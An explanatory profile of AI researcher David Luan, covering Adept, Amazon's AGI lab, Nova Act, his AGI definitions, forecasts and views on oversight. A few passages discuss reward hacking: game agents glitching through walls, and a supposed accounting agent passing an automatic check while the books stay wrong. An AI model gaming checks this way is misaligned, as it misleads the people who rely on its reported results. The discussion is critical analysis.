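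Abbeel's group carried on, and on December 1, 2026, it released Ergo, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify) for software engineering and agent work. In Amazon's (2026) tests on tasks drawn from its own businesses, Ergo scored 65.4%, higher than any other open-weight model tested but well below the closed models Claude Opus 5.5 (85.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (80.8%). Forrester analyst Mike Gualtieri said Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone", according to Herrera (2026) in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*.

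Nova Act also continued after the San Francisco site closed. Amazon stopped treating most of its Nova models as a development priority but kept Nova Act and Nova 2 Lite, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models*. In late 2026, Nova Act is a working product, but its main published scores are at least a year old, and browser agents have improved a lot since then. A leaderboard run by Steel.dev, a company that sells tools for such agents, lists a top score of 97% on Online-Mind2Web, another test of browser tasks. That score isn't directly comparable with Nova Act's results on REAL Bench, but Nova Act's lead from 2025 is no longer evidence that it is among the best.

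### Adept's people at other labs

In his departure post Luan also claimed that Adept's "tech/people now drive computer-use efforts at every major lab". This was true of Amazon when he wrote it. He had led the work, Silverthorn was running the research on training agent models, and Szot was still on the team. Luan also said the lab had scaled up training methods invented at Adept.

There is much less evidence elsewhere. Odena and Nye link Adept to Meta, but their job titles don't show that they work on computer use, let alone lead it. Databricks isn't usually counted among the major AI labs. GeekWire listed none of the four other co-founders at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Less senior Adept hires may have gone to those labs, and their current jobs would be the best test of the claim.

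Adept was free to license its technology to other companies, but Amazon is the only licensee on record. Anyone could download Persimmon-8B and Fuyu-8B, though no major lab is known to have built its agents on them. Adept more plausibly influenced other people's ideas, because it showed ACT-1 operating websites in 2022, well before OpenAI released a browser agent. But a lab could have learned from that demonstration without hiring anyone from Adept or using its technology.

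## What has Luan said about agents, AGI timelines and safety?

Luan said he was leaving Amazon because AGI was close. The strength of that claim depends on what he means by AGI, which he has defined several times since 2022.

### Anything a person can do at a computer

In September 2022, Adept's team jointly signed the ACT-1 announcement, which described general intelligence as a system that can do anything a person can do in front of a computer. A month later Luan, then Adept's chief executive, said it meant being able to do anything you can put into words, according to *How Adept AI Is Building General Intelligence to Enhance Human Performance* (Back, 2022). He still distinguished general intelligence from AGI then, but by March 2024 he was using the announcement's definition for AGI.

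Luan told Latent Space that he disliked definitions of AGI that involve replacing people, because he didn't think AGI would happen that way. When he worked at OpenAI, it defined AGI as a system that outperforms humans at economically valuable tasks. He later called this an "almost doomer" goal.

At Amazon, Luan adjusted his definition of AGI twice. In February 2025 he said on Unsupervised Learning that AGI would do anything *useful* that a person does on a computer, and he added a second test, that it could learn a new task as fast as a human generalist. In August 2025 he told Heath that the first big milestone would be a model that could "help" people with any task on a computer.

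If Luan meant "help" literally, the 2025 wording sets a much lower bar. A model that can do anything a person does at a computer has to run a payroll and write a sound legal brief on its own, while chatbots already help people with both. He probably didn't intend this, since he had also talked about helping people when he ran Adept, but the wording makes it hard to say when anyone has reached the milestone.

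All of these versions leave out physical work, though Luan has always liked robotics. They don't require an AI to improve itself either. When Heath mentioned that OpenAI's Sam Altman now thought of AGI in those terms, Luan asked "to what end". Luan also never attached a success rate to the definition, which is more surprising because he cares so much about reliability.

### Why he thinks agents are the missing piece

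Shortly before Nova Act's launch in March 2025, Luan told GeekWire that agents were "the last missing piece on the path to general intelligence". His argument starts with how language models learn, which is by predicting the next word in text that people wrote. He regards this as imitation, in which the model learns which word tends to come next but not why it is right. He said that when someone asked an early model to order a pizza, it just pretended to be a Domino's employee.

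He also thinks that prediction alone can't lead to new knowledge, because training penalises a model for writing anything that isn't in its data. Reinforcement learning can discover new things, but in his view it is far too slow when a system starts with no knowledge. Such a system can learn an Atari game by trial and error, but it would take an impractically long time to rediscover human language and then work out how to file a tax return.

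Luan once debated a Berkeley professor who believed that building AGI would take as much computation as evolution had used. Luan thought it would take less if the model first copied what people already know and then learned by trying things. He said he had held this view since 2020.

The second stage teaches the model the consequences of its actions. In the simulated workplaces that Luan's Amazon lab built, the model proposed a goal for itself, attempted it, and got feedback on whether it had, for example, calculated depreciation correctly. An agent that practises this way can learn that a delete button is dangerous. Borrowing a comparison from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Luan said nobody would train a tennis player by having them watch videos 99% of the time and play for the other 1%.

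He also had a practical reason. He told Heath that useful text on the web was running out and had never helped much in training agents. Agents need examples of long workflows and places to practise them. Amazon had plenty of both because its internal teams do almost every kind of work a large company does, from procurement to running medical clinics.

Grading is harder, because software can check whether an agent booked the right flight but can't easily check whether legal advice is good. Luan's solution was to have models judge the answers, since they are better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. Training would then make the model keep trying until it judged its own answer to be good. The risk is that the model will learn to make the kinds of mistakes it can't recognise. Luan also expected skill at checkable problems to carry over to vaguer ones.

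By August 2025, Luan sounded less sure that agents were the *last* piece needed for AGI. He called learning from consequences "one of the big missing pieces" and said four crucial research problems remained before AGI. He didn't name them, so they may all have been parts of the agent problem.

### Reliability first

At Adept, Luan planned to give agents steadily more abstract jobs while keeping them extremely reliable. He told Latent Space that businesses couldn't use anything that wasn't "in the nines", meaning 99% or better. He later gave the example of an accounting agent that deletes a third of a customer's entries one time in seven, which nobody would keep using however well it did the other six times.

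He saw this as good for research as well as sales. Customers who trust an agent give it harder work, and Adept turned the jobs its agents couldn't do into new tests. He had little respect for public benchmarks, which he compared in 2025 to the megapixel wars between early digital cameras. (Six months later he was pleased to see Nova Act at the top of one.)

In August 2025, Luan told Heath that the goal was 99% reliability and that several businesses were already getting more than 95% from Nova Act. Four months later, Amazon's figure for early customers was 90%, though Luan may have been talking about the best of those customers. An agent that is 90% reliable fails ten times as often as one that is 99% reliable.

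Luan set a higher standard for research. In February 2025, he said the milestone he was waiting for was a training method that could take any task and, days later, produce an agent that got it right 100% of the time.

### What critics have said

Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, raised the most serious doubt about this plan before Luan's lab existed. At a September 2022 event with Luan, he said people had tried many ways of making models reliable, including reinforcement learning, but he felt "there's still something deeper missing" (Motamedi 2022, in *Words into Action*). If he is right, more practice in simulated offices could raise an agent's scores without making it reliable in unfamiliar settings.

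Luan said at the time that he agreed with a lot of this. He gave his best reply in February 2025, when he told Unsupervised Learning that he didn't expect more computing power alone to make today's methods work. He was confident because he had looked at the remaining problems and estimated how hard they were, and none seemed to require a quantum computer or a replacement for gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network. That is an expert's judgement rather than evidence. Browser agents have improved a lot since then, which supports his view, but mostly on tests that their developers can prepare for.

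The podcast's host, Jacob Efron, also asked him about Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and other critics who doubt that language models can think originally. Luan replied that there were already counterexamples. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had played original moves, and OpenAI's game-playing systems had found ways to glitch through walls and finish levels faster.

Both examples learned by reinforcement learning in games with clear scores, and neither is a language model. But Luan had never claimed that language models alone were enough, so he and LeCun disagree less than it seems. LeCun has since raised over $1 billion for a company to build world models of the physical environment, according to The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs*. Luan and Abbeel had listed world models among their own lab's interests. Luan and LeCun still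 disagree about whether a language model is the right place to start.

The wall-glitching example also counts against Luan's method. Those systems earned their reward by exploiting a fault in the game, which AI researchers call reward hacking. An agent in a simulated accounting office could similarly pass the automatic check while leaving the books wrong.

Swyx, a host of Latent Space, worried instead that companies would make agents reliable by making them narrow. If a company fine-tunes a model for each customer's work, he said, "that doesn't look like AGI to me". Luan agreed that there was a trade-off, but thought most developers were still far from having to choose. He wanted each new job to provide more training data for the model instead of becoming a fixed list of steps. Adept and Amazon then both partly adopted fixed steps. Adept Workflow Language and Nova Act get much of their reliability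 from people who break the job up in advance, so Swyx's objection applies better to those products than to Luan's research.

### Timelines

Luan has made several predictions with dates, but none of them is a date for AGI:

| When | Role | What he said | Due by | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Adept chief executive | Everyone will have an AI teammate for arbitrary tasks "in a couple of years" | about March 2026 | Latent Space |
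| February 2025 | Head of Amazon's AGI Lab | AGI is "really not super far away" | no date | Unsupervised Learning |
| August 2025 | Head of Amazon's AGI Lab | A "GPT for RL agents" moment is less than a year off | August 2026 | Heath |
| August 2025 | Head of Amazon's AGI Lab | In five years, six or seven more kinds of AI product will look as obvious as chatbots | August 2030 | Heath |
| February 2026 | Leaving Amazon | "with AGI so close" | no date | GeekWire |

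In August 2025 Luan said "If you believe AGI is two to five years away", but he didn't say he believed this himself, though he may. He added that some people were becoming more optimistic and others less, and that it didn't matter. His point was that his lab had to move fast in any case. Adept lists three other media appearances from 2023 and 2024 with AGI in their titles, so he may have given dates elsewhere.

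The AI teammate forecast was about half right. Several companies offer agents that operate a browser, and the best now do very well on public tests. But predicting that they would handle "arbitrary tasks" was too optimistic. In the tests that Amazon published with Ergo, even Claude Opus 5.5 failed about one task in seven, the same rate as in Luan's accounting example, although most failures do far less damage than deleting a customer's records.

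His August 2025 forecast is harder to judge because he didn't define the "GPT moment". He seems to have meant that practice in a huge number of simulated environments would produce broadly capable agents, much as training on a huge amount of text had produced GPT. Amazon announced nothing like that before the deadline. By then Luan had left and Amazon had announced the closure of the San Francisco site. Agents elsewhere got much better over the same year, but it isn't clear that this method was the reason.

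Adept had made bolder predictions in 2022, when Luan ran it. The ACT-1 announcement said that "a few years from now" people would mostly use computers through natural language, and that the interfaces of the time would seem as archaic as landline phones. Four years later, people still routinely use menus and buttons. Luan had already backed away from this prediction by February 2025, when he said AI would add new ways of using a computer to the existing ones.

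In the same interview he said that AGI would spread through society slowly. He cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process that doesn't get faster limits how much faster the whole can get. If AI does 80% of a job ten times faster, the whole job is only about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the job would be only five times faster, because people would still have to do the other 20%. Luan expected the main bottlenecks to be people, company processes and social acceptance. So when he wrote a year later that AGI was close, he didn't necessarily mean that most people's work was about to change.

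### Safety, oversight and jobs

Adept briefly addressed safety in its ACT-1 announcement, saying that systems like ACT-1 could cause harm "if misused or misaligned with user preferences". The company planned to collect large-scale human feedback and judge its models by how well they satisfied users. It also planned to use machine learning techniques and a careful, staged release to counter misuse.

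User feedback would catch an agent that books the wrong flight, but it is much less likely to catch a mistake the user can't see or an agent that pleases its user at someone else's expense. The passage doesn't mention any test a model would have to pass before release.

At the event with Liang that month, Luan said the field had "a lot, lot more to invest" in safety, according to the transcript in Motamedi. He expected standard tools to deal with simpler problems such as inappropriate output, but called the longer-term risks "definitely, definitely much harder", without saying what they were. When Liang brought up misuse, Luan, who was himself building models that can act, gave the example of someone connecting a large code-writing model to reinforcement-learning agents to break into computer systems.

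From the start, Adept also promised to keep people in control. Its investor Greylock wrote in April 2022 that the team believed humans had to be "in the driver's seat" on the way to AGI. Customers' employees supervised the agents, and Luan told Latent Space that they could review every step an agent had taken. He said that when agents failed, they often just stopped, and detected that they had failed.

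This kind of oversight depends on the agent detecting its own mistakes. If it deletes the wrong records and doesn't detect the error, nobody steps in. Luan also wanted people to intervene less over time. In 2025 he complained that businesses still couldn't trust agents in a "fire-and-forget way" and said that was the problem to solve. A more reliable agent needs less supervision, but people who rarely check an agent's work are more likely to miss a serious failure.

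He was more consistent about jobs. As Adept's chief executive, he said the company would always aim to help workers rather than replace them, partly on principle and partly for business reasons, since people who work alongside an agent show it how to do things it can't yet do. He found robotics less exciting as a business because it looked more like replacing workers. At Amazon, he still wanted to build a "universal teammate" for office workers.

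Luan said the employees who used Adept's agents were the most excited about them, because they became supervisors and no longer had to do the dull parts of their jobs. That may be true of the people he met. But if one supervisor with several agents can do the work of several people, an employer may decide it needs fewer people, even though Luan aims to help workers.

There is very little from Luan on regulation. When an interviewer asked in October 2022 how Adept was helping with AI governance, he talked about its products, saying that humans were always at the centre of its work and that the goal was to help them perform better, according to Back. A profile on the website that hosts the Unsupervised Learning transcript reports that he worries about regulatory capture, because lawmakers who don't understand AI are easier for people with ulterior motives to influence. The profile gives no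 source for this, so it is weak evidence of his view.

At Amazon, Luan mostly treated trust as a training problem. When Heath said it was terrifying to imagine giving models that "confidently lie" access to a bank account, Luan replied that agents need different training from chatbots, training that teaches them the consequences of their actions. In that interview, he didn't discuss regulation, deliberate misuse, or the possibility that capable agents might pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

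### After Amazon

Luan's departure post gave only a general idea of his plans. He said he would spend all his time "teaching AI systems brand new capabilities" and that he had "a bet for what's next", as GeekWire reported. He counted the first GPT models and Adept's agents as his earlier bets, so he probably has an idea that few others are working on yet. He also told his colleagues he was excited to "swing at the next idea", according to CRN. As of December 2026, he isn't publicly known to have started a company, raised money or joined another lab.

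Developers normally give a model broad general knowledge first and specialise it afterwards. While Luan was at Amazon, The Information named him among the researchers who thought this order didn't make much sense. He asked why developers should spend so much effort teaching a model about poetry or horticulture if it is going to write code or handle refunds.

He had said nearly the opposite in February 2025, when he compared a specialist legal model to a law student, who does a general degree first. He may have changed his mind about how to train models, and a new training method would fit with "brand new capabilities". But nothing he has said connects this idea to his bet. If he wants to work on the problems he thought remained before AGI, he will also need a lot of money for computing power.
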